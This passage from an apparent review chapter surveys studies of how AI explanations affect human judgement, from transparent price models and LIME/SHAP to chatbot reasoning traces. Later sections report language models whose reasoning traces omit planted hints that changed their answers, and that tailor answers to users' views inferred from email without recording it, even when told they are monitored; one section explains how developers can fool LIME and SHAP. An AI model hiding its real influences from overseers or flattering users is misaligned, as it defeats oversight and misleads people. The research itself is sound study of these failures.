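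Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting this mistake, though it should have made the mistake easy to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who had correctly worked out the model's high prediction may also have used it as the starting point for their own estimate. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

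The fourth experiment removed the high starting point by not asking its 800 participants to guess the model's prediction. Those who saw the formula still corrected the model less. But when the screen warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, those who saw the formula and those who didn't no longer differed significantly, and both groups made better estimates. These results fit the distraction explanation well, although the researchers did not measure attention directly.

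The researchers had found the model's weakness by reading its formula, which put a very high price on bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. A published rule can therefore help an auditor who studies it in advance, even if it distracts someone who has to judge one case at a time. Participants shown the eight-fact visible model, which put the most information on the screen, did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until users ask for them and having users make their own estimates first.

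### Transparent models against LIME and SHAP

Comparisons between a transparent model and a post hoc explanation usually differ in the model as well as the display. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) avoided this by showing the same model in two ways. The model linked facts about houses, or about patients' risk of diabetes, in a causal diagram. For example, highway access affected property tax, which affected house prices.

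In such a model, some inputs can stop mattering. If a user sets the property tax to a fixed amount, highway access can no longer affect the price by changing the tax. The diagram showed this by blurring the arrows that led to the tax. In the other display, SHAP charts showed each input's importance, which was zero for any input that had stopped mattering.

Hoque and Mueller asked 18 people without training in machine learning to reach a target, such as lowering a house's predicted price from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes as possible. Each person used both the SHAP chart and the diagram. With SHAP, they changed inputs that had no effect an average of 5.68 times, compared with 3.00 times with the diagram. They tried these inputs even though the SHAP chart showed that they had zero importance, and some people thought the inputs might start to matter later.

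The total number of changes fell only from 12.74 to 10.21, a difference that could be due to chance, and people did not finish faster. They rated their understanding much higher with the diagram (6.11 against 4.34 out of 7) but trusted the two displays about equally. One participant also felt that they had learned about house prices. Any diagram of causes risks misleading people in this way, because it can describe the model perfectly and still be wrong about the real world.

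Dubey and colleagues tested whether people could tell what a model had decided from its explanation alone. Their transparent model, SPAM, extends a weighted sum by adding terms for pairs of inputs:

score = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

The model's task was to identify birds. Its weights wᵢⱼ allow for combinations of features, so a red wing and a short beak together can count for more than the two separately. Participants studied eight photographs, each shown with the model's decision and the seven most important terms behind it. They then saw explanations for new birds, without the photographs, and chose which of two species the model had picked.

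People were right 71 per cent of the time with SPAM, 67 per cent with a plain weighted sum, and 65 per cent with LIME explanations of a neural network. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Dubey and colleagues also used SHAP as a comparison, but they describe significance tests only for LIME and the weighted sum. Each test had about 150 participants, and the researchers excluded anyone who got the first answer wrong.

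The plain weighted sum was only two points ahead of LIME, so transparency alone made little difference here. Participants saw a short list of contributions, much like a feature attribution, rather than the model itself. The advantage of the transparent models was that this list was exact. Even SPAM was transparent only in its last step, because an ordinary neural network had first turned each photograph into features such as wing colour. With both SPAM and LIME, people did best when the explanation had seven terms and worse when it had more.

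### Seven weeks with a visible model

Few people would study a model for as long at home as they do in an experiment. McAreavey and colleagues installed a smart radiator valve in ten households in London and south-west England and followed the 18 adults who used it for seven weeks. The system, called Squid, lowered the heating when electricity was expensive. Its model was a straight line with two numbers, which Squid adjusted whenever someone changed the temperature by hand. At the start, the line was

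target temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price in pence

so Squid would aim for about 19.6 degrees at a price of 10 pence and 17.1 degrees at 20 pence. The app called the first number the user's preferred temperature if energy were free, and the second their price sensitivity. It showed the line as a chart, and a separate screen used four more detailed charts to show how the model had learned.

People hardly used the screen of charts. They ranked six parts of the app from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used). The panel for changing the temperature came first in every ranking, while the charts averaged 1.46. One man complained of having "four graphs for a radiator". Others said they wanted the results and had no interest in how the system reached them.

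Yet McAreavey and colleagues found no users who misunderstood what Squid was learning. In an earlier study of a similar thermostat, several users wrongly believed that it learned which temperature they liked at each time of day. The visible model may not explain this difference, because the two studies differed in many other ways. Squid's users also had half an hour of training, short videos and weekly calls with the researchers, and all but one had education beyond secondary school.

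Their understanding was also limited. Nobody connected the two numbers with the height and slope of the line, and there was no particular evidence that anyone understood how Squid updated them. Some asked how Squid could know what temperature they would prefer if energy were free, since it never had been. The shaded band around the line, which showed the model's uncertainty, also confused most of them, and one woman took it for her comfort zone.

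People used explanations more when something might be wrong. In the last four weeks, the researchers staged attacks on the system, for example by feeding it false temperature settings, and asked people to watch for them. A written log of what Squid had done and the page with the simple chart were now among the parts people used most, but people still ignored the detailed charts.

Seeing the model also let two people criticise its design. Both said the straight line was the wrong shape. One thought it should curve or level off at a minimum temperature, since a household may accept a cooler room when prices rise but not an ever colder one. They could hardly have made that criticism from a message such as "the price went up, so I lowered the heating".

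## When do explanations mislead the people they are meant to help?

An explanation can give people a false picture of how a system works. It can also be accurate and still lead them to accept a wrong result, as when people who could see a price formula kept their own estimates too close to its inflated valuation. Making explanations more faithful will prevent only some of these failures, because others come from the way people read the explanation.

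### Feeling that one understands

People overestimate how well they understand even everyday mechanisms, a tendency the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. In their experiments, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises them, people felt they knew how things like bicycles and zips work until they had to explain them in detail, and then their confidence fell sharply. A wrong idea can also survive a correct explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners use to protect an oversimplified understanding.

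Chromik and colleagues found a similar illusion with AI systems. After seeing explanations, people felt they understood a model's behaviour but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Shapley values had a similar effect in the French loan experiment. When an explanation of one decision is easy to follow, people may think they understand the whole rule.

The illusion is a problem for any study that relies on ratings. McAreavey and colleagues describe a review by Rong and others of 97 user studies published between 2018 and 2022. Explanations raised perceived understanding in these studies, but their effect on trust and satisfaction was unclear. Rong and others also warned that people may give an explanation a low rating because it revealed a weakness in the model. A designer who drops the lowest-rated explanation could therefore be dropping the most informative one.

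### Empty reasons

In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues published an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a photocopier.

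People often cite this result without mentioning that when the person had 20 pages, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason (24 per cent agreed in both cases). The real reason persuaded 42 per cent. Participants seem to have paid more attention to the reason when the favour was larger, though the groups were small.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea in 2019 with an app that recommended food. Their 30 participants received no explanation, an empty one or a real one, and the empty explanations produced about as much reported trust as the real ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference. Choosing a meal, like letting someone copy five pages, also has lower stakes than applying for a loan, and an applicant who is refused might not be satisfied with "we based this decision on your data".

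Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggest why empty explanations might work. Checking every explanation takes effort, so people form a general impression of a system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve.

### Hiding what a model uses

An explanation can match nearly all of a program's decisions and still hide how it makes them. Suppose a lender's program secretly refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 live in the district, and 190 of those have moved house in the past year, compared with 20 of the other 800. The explanation "we refuse people who have moved recently" would match 190 refusals and 780 approvals, or 97 per cent of the decisions, without mentioning the district.

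In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a way to generate misleading explanations and showed in a study that these could manipulate domain experts' trust in a model. They point out that an explanation can closely imitate a model without reflecting the model's biases.

LIME and SHAP are open to another trick, which Dylan Slack and others demonstrated in 2020. Both methods run the program on artificial variations of a case. A dishonest developer can design the program to detect these variations and apply a harmless rule to them, while applying a discriminatory rule to real people. The explanation then describes the harmless rule. A lay user can't detect either trick by reading the explanation, but an auditor with access to the program could change only an applicant's district and see whether the decision changes.

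### Fitting what people already believe

An unfaithful explanation can win trust even when nobody intends to deceive. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. Each explanation highlighted part of a picture and came with a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The researchers had invented both the highlights and the scores, so they could pair a sensible-looking highlight with a score as low as 0.05.

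In one task, the classifiers distinguished male from female butterflies, and only the students learned how to tell them apart. In another, the classifiers distinguished two lung conditions on X-rays, which the doctors already knew how to do. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (reject the model) to 2 (recommend it). The table shows how much higher the average answer was when the highlight was in the right place, and when the score was high instead of low.

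| | Butterflies, taught | Butterflies, untaught | X-rays, doctors | X-rays, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right place, high score | +1.5 | −0.1 | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Right place, low score | +1.05 | +0.25 | +1.11 | 0 |
| High score, right place | +0.5 | +0.45 | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High score, wrong place | +0.05 | +0.8 | +0.11 | +0.09 |

People who knew the subject trusted a model much more when the explanation highlighted the area where they would have looked themselves, even if the faithfulness score (F) indicated that the explanation had little to do with the model. One doctor found the highlighted area "more important than any F value stats".

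Han and colleagues conclude that people without subject knowledge base their trust on faithfulness instead. The evidence for this is weaker, since only one of the four relevant differences was significant under their strict threshold. For the X-rays, the people without medical knowledge were computer science students, who hardly responded to the faithfulness score even though they should find it easier to interpret than most people would. Real explanations also rarely come with such a score.

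The result for people with subject knowledge is also relevant to lay users, because someone who knows nothing about AI may still have firm views about the subject. Most loan applicants have some idea of what makes a borrower reliable, and a false reason that fits this idea may well convince them. This is a problem for designers who aim to make explanations plausible.

### Faults that nobody suspects

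An image classifier may learn to rely on a spurious cue, something that happens to accompany the right answer in its training pictures. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), the researchers planted such cues. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to look for the tag instead of examining the bones. They measured a model's dependence on a cue as

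P( f(x with the cue) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

where j is the class that the cue accompanies in training. This is the probability that adding the cue to a picture from which it was absent, and which the model had put in another class, makes the model choose j. The researchers counted a model as relying on the cue if the result was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue.

The researchers first compared the explanations by computer. Feature attributions highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they often did so even for models that ignored it. In pictures without the tag, they gave no clear sign that a model had learned to rely on it. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew what to look for.

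They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers. Only some were told about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the model's predictions either alone or with one of three explanations: a feature attribution, the training images that most influenced the result, or a measure of how much the model depended on a named concept, such as stripes. The table shows the median ratings of models that relied on a spurious cue, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

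| | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Dependence on named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but their median rating of 3 was neutral, so this doubt would not necessarily stop anyone from using a faulty model. People who saw the training images also gave a normal model a 3. Only people who knew about the cues and saw the measure of named concepts tended to reject the faulty models, and someone has to think of a concept before that measure can test for it.

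LIME did better with the newsgroup classifier described earlier because words such as "Posting" were in the message and were obviously unrelated to religion. An explanation of one case reveals little about cues that appear only in other cases. A loan applicant could read a faithful explanation of her refusal and have no way of knowing that the program treats another group of applicants absurdly.

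### Agreeing whether the system is right or wrong

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong output. Explanations should reduce it by exposing bad reasoning, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the studies that seemed to support this used AI systems much more accurate than their users. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with help from an AI system, but the system alone scored 87.0 per cent. Anything that makes people agree more with such a system will improve their results.

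Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. Across three tasks, 1,626 participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People and the system together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve on showing the system's confidence. Explanations often made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

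A beer review in the paper shows how an explanation can mislead. If the system highlights praise in the opening sentence, a reader may stop there and miss the negative ending. In a pilot study, highlighting the evidence for both verdicts reduced this effect. A later design that showed both sides only when the system was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy either.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting passages had no detectable effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people given one of the richer forms of advice followed correct advice more often than people given a simpler form (77.4 against 67.8 per cent of the time), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 against 43.8 per cent). Their overall share of appropriate responses was still higher, at about 67 per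 cent against 62, because the system was right in three-quarters of cases. If it had been right in only half, the same behaviour would have raised that share by less than one percentage point.

### How much do explanations help on average?

The most thorough recent estimate comes from Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies. Haag converted each result to a common scale:

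difference = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies between people. People who received a system's advice and explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who had no help, but only 0.09 more accurate than people who received the advice alone, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with only the advice about 52 or 53 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no benefit.

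Even that estimate may be too high. The advantage over advice alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that reported results selectively, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is compatible with no effect. The advantage did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) also found no significant benefit over the system's predictions alone in an earlier meta-analysis of far fewer studies.

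Haag measured accuracy rather than reliance, so an average effect near zero doesn't mean that explanations leave people's behaviour unchanged. Explanations can make people more accurate when the system is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and these effects can cancel out, as they largely did in Bansal and colleagues' work.

Explanations seem to have a clearer effect on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it.

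Reviews that count successful studies can give a more favourable impression of explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. But a count ignores the size of each improvement, and one of the larger gains the review cites, from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, came from AI assistance that included both predictions and explanations. Much of that gain may be due to the predictions, as was apparently the case for the 0.52 in Haag's analysis.

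### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the idea that overreliance is inevitable. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking a system against the benefit of being right. In a simplified form, someone will check when

b × (q − p) > c

where b is the reward for a right answer, p is the chance that the system is right, q is the chance of being right after checking, and c is the cost of the effort. Suppose a right answer earns 20 pence, the system is right 80 per cent of the time and checking always reveals the truth. Checking is then worth 4 pence. A person who finds the work worth 6 pence will just accept the answer, but an explanation that reduces the cost to 2 pence makes checking worthwhile.

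Explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies, in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to use, and people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when a right answer paid more.

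Later work fits this account. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in one experiment, and 210 corrected spelling and grammar in another. Full explanations reduced overreliance more than partial ones, which the researchers had designed to make people think. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), heat maps cut the median error rate of experts in a manufacturing task by a factor of five. An expert can quickly look at the spot a heat map highlights.

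By this argument, explanations are less likely to help with decisions about people. Someone can check a path or a spelling on the spot, but can't tell from a list of the facts behind a loan decision whether the applicant would have repaid. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, every kind of explanation made people worse at resisting wrong advice. The formula also implies that checking becomes less worthwhile as systems improve. If the system in the example were right 99 per cent of the time, checking would be worth only a fifth of a penny, so people would have little reason to look for mistakes.

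### Making people think first

Designers can also force people to think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. The participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and choose a replacement. In one version, they had to answer before they saw the system's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to click a button to see them, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds. The system misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

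| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forced to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the system was wrong, people's success rate more than tripled if they were forced to think, but they still did much worse than people without any AI. The three versions did not differ significantly. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done slightly worse when the system was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing people to think is therefore more useful where wrongly accepting the system's answer does more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

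People also found the forced versions more complex. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings might choose the least safe one.

The benefits may also be unequal. Buçinca and colleagues report that people who enjoy effortful thinking gained more. The difference was clear on the complete task, where their success rate when the system was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while everyone else's rose from 3 to 6 per cent. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8 to 29 per cent for those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent for the rest.

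Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three such methods failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Warnings are a simpler alternative. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases in experiments set in a medical context. The specific warning about an unusual apartment also helped people correct the price model described earlier, but a designer can give such a warning only about a problem that somebody has foreseen.

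*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that these designs still explain only the system's recommendation. It proposes that a system should help people examine the options they are considering. For example, a doctor who suspected pneumonia would see the evidence for and against it instead of an argument for the system's diagnosis.

People may also need time to learn from a system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) discusses a meta-analysis in which people working with AI did no better, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone, and attributes this result to researchers' neglect of human learning. Haag's average of 0.09 excludes studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, as preparation for the next one.

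## What do a chatbot's explanations and reasoning traces tell its users?

Most of the systems described so far need a second program to explain them, but a chatbot can write its own fluent explanations on any subject. Suppose the refused loan applicant describes her finances to a chatbot and asks whether to try another lender, and it advises her to wait a year. If she asks why, it will give a reason, but it could have given an equally sensible one for the opposite advice. She may also be able to open a panel showing the text the model generated before it answered. The stated reason and this text may each leave out what led to the advice.

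### After the answer, before it, and underneath it

When a user asks a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given, the model generates text that fits the conversation so far, including that answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that this text is not an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the mechanical process that produced the answer. The text may still name the true cause, but the procedure does not ensure that it will.

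A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can help to produce it, since the model generates each new word partly from the words already there. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes into them to test how much the answer depends on the trace. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that this dependence varied greatly from task to task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, as it might for a long calculation. But a model may also keep generating "reasoning" long after its answer is settled. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show only a summary of the trace for their newer models, and the summary may also leave things out.

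A separate program measures the numbers inside the chatbot's network while it runs and translates a few of them into something readable, such as a guess at the user's age. This readout is a direct inspection of the model's internal state, like the live displays of a robot's drives, and does not depend on the text the model generates.

### Planting a hint

A faithful trace would mention anything that changed the answer. Researchers can't list everything that affects a language model, so they add one influence themselves and look for it in the trace. Young did this with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in four steps:

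1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the option in the hint.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

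If a hint changes 40 answers and 30 of the traces acknowledge it, the rate is 75 per cent. Young used 498 questions, and the models switched 10,276 times. Another language model judged the traces and found an acknowledgement in 69.7 per cent of them. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with a model's size. They also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Traces that acknowledged it |
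|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints at the top are the ones an ordinary user is most likely to supply. People tell chatbots what their doctor thinks, or what the chatbot told them last week. The traces left out these two influences most often.

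The rates depend heavily on the method. When Young judged the same cases by searching for key phrases and sending the doubtful ones to a panel of three models, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier test by Yanda Chen and others had found 39 per cent for that model and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that the newer test used blunter hints and defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that the model may have changed between the tests. The rates are therefore useful for comparing models within one test, but they are not fixed properties of the models.

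Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

Most of these tests use wrong hints, so they may overstate how often models disclose the hints they use. In 2026 tests, more than twenty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT and Gemini models, disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, although for the newest models the testers could judge only summaries of the reasoning. Young describes a more extreme result by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model can often support a right answer with ordinary working and never mention where it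 got the answer. Much of what people tell a chatbot in daily use is true, so the influence of what they say may be harder to find in the trace than these tests suggest.

Researchers can test a model's post hoc explanation by treating it as a rule and checking whether the model's other decisions fit. If a chatbot rejects a loan application and gives short employment as the reason, it should also reject other applications from people with short employment. In one version of the test, language models' explanations failed even though the models wrote the other applications themselves, which should make the test easier to pass.

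### When the chatbot has read the user's email

A chatbot can also pick up a user's opinions from her files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each question came with material that revealed which side the user favoured, either in her message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of her mailbox. The material either stated her preference or implied it, for example through a chain of emails.

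The researchers measured how often an answer took the user's side although the trace recorded no decision to tailor it:

unrecorded tailoring = F × (1 − V)

Here F is the share of answers that take the user's side, and V is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. If half the answers take the user's side and 40 per cent of their traces record the decision, then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent, of all answers take the user's side without recording the decision in the trace.

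All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between the two routes was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Answers matched the user's views only about half the time, and Gema and colleagues did not establish that the material caused each match, so some of the apparent tailoring may be coincidence. But a user who checks the trace to see whether a chatbot is agreeing with her just to please her gets the least help when the chatbot has inferred her views from her own email. She is probably also least likely to suspect such agreement in that case.

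### Can people spot a wrong answer?

Even a perfectly faithful trace might not help anyone decide whether to believe an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore considers a third quality besides faithfulness and plausibility, called utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

An experiment from May 2026 measured this with five groups of about 25 people. Each person judged a language model's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from a competitive Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers chose people without the expertise to solve the problems, and deducted 25 cents from their bonus for each wrong judgement.

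One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. A fourth read an explanation by a language model told to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth read arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It can be calculated from the two columns before it because half of all the answers were wrong. For the group that saw only the answers, it is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47 per cent.

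| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 41% |

The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, making people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who read a one-sided explanation accepted more right and wrong answers. But people who saw a trace accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. They judged answers correctly 60.4 per cent of the time, the same rate as people who read both sides, compared with 53.8 per cent for people who saw no explanation.

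The researchers also describe explanations as creating "false trust", but wrong answers made up the largest share of accepted answers when people had no explanation. The rates of false trust they report were also highest without an explanation for every problem whose answer people did not already know.

The experiment is too small to settle the matter. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the difference between 54 and 47 per cent could easily be due to chance. The benefit of the trace is also uncertain. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar pattern, in which written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent without clearly changing how people treated wrong advice. It cautions against reading this as evidence that people could tell correct advice from wrong advice.

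Presenting arguments for and against is still a promising format. It was the only one with which people accepted clearly fewer of the wrong answers, and more of the right ones, than the group without explanations, though the numbers are small. A one-sided explanation gives lay readers no starting point for doubting the answer. But a language model can argue against any answer, even a correct one. In the paper's example, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make in such a calculation, like forgetting to halve the result, without showing that the model had made any of them. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics cannot dismiss such a list. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 61.5 per cent of judgements were correct with both sides and 80 per cent with the answer alone. These percentages are probably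 based on few cases, but they suggest that a made-up objection can unsettle someone who was right.

People also said that 83 per cent of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent of the traces. The explanations they rated most helpful for this had no connection with the process, because the instructions for writing them supplied only the problem and the answer, whereas the model generated the trace while working out the answer.

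Whether users found a trace helpful strongly affected whether they believed the answer. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. Their judgements were correct 56 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67 per cent when they did not, so a clear and helpful trace was a poor reason to believe an answer.

### Puzzles in pictures and puzzles in words

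In the exam experiment, people could not check what they read. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two tasks that differ in how easily people can check the AI's support. In one, 100 students looked for the missing panel in a three-by-three visual pattern. In the other, 80 students answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone did ten items, and the AI was right about six of them. Each group of 20 saw the AI's answer either alone or with some form of support.

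On the visual puzzles, people averaged 53.5 per cent with the AI's answer alone, 57.0 per cent with a language model's explanation, and 60.5 per cent when they saw the probability the model had given to each option. When the AI was wrong, 16.2 per cent of those with an explanation found the right answer, compared with 37.5 per cent of those with probabilities. According to the first version of the paper, explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors.

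A later version withdrew much of this. It reports that the differences in recovery on the visual puzzles were not statistically significant, and that no form of support was reliably better than giving the answer alone. The first version already gave reason for doubt, because it listed the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, which two different measures would almost never produce.

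The logic questions gave a clearer result, and one that favours explanations:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

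Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations worked here because the questions were also in words, so readers could follow the argument without translating it into shapes. This fits the finding from the maze experiments that explanations help when they make answers easy to check. However, Bansal and colleagues had found no reliable benefit from explanations on questions from the same kind of test, so the result may depend on the particular explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' study, explanations by human experts helped much less than the language model's. Even with the best support, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. Showing them the model's probabilities helped little, because the model often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%.

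The first version of the paper also called trust and confidence poor guides to performance. In a preliminary study with 27 students, explanations raised confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy stayed at about 49 per cent. But in the two larger experiments, accuracy was also highest with the form of support that people trusted most. These were probabilities for the visual puzzles and the language model's explanations for the logic questions.

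### Wording, length and sources

A chatbot's developer can considerably change how convincing its explanations sound. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write neutral, somewhat persuasive and extremely persuasive versions of explanations. The explanations made people follow the AI more, even when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. The researchers wanted the strongest possible effect, and their most persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language that a commercial chatbot might avoid.

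*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in language models' answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers any better. People also overestimated how accurate the answers were, but they judged accuracy better when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

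Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, looked for features of a language model's answers that might help people rely on them appropriately. They first listened to people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, then ran an experiment with 308 people. Supporting details made people rely on answers more. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanation contained inconsistencies.

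Lay readers can notice an inconsistency in an explanation, such as two different dates for the same event, without knowing the subject. If a developer removed all contradictions from the explanations but left the answers unchanged, these readers would lose one of the few warnings they can use.

A source gives the user something outside the conversation to check, though it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had 21 online workers compare pairs of answers, one based on relevant documents and the other on thin material or none. At first, the workers trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons. This rose to 165 after they saw notes on the answers' sources, on the support for individual statements or on gaps in coverage.

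The notes were always true and sometimes blunt. One stated that a response "has no traceable origin". To show such a note in ordinary use, a chatbot would have to detect the weakness in its own answer, and its owner would have to be willing to display it. Even with the notes, the workers failed to prefer the better answer in 45 per cent of comparisons. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion, and some favoured a weaker answer because it was clearer or gave practical suggestions.

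### The chatbot's picture of its user

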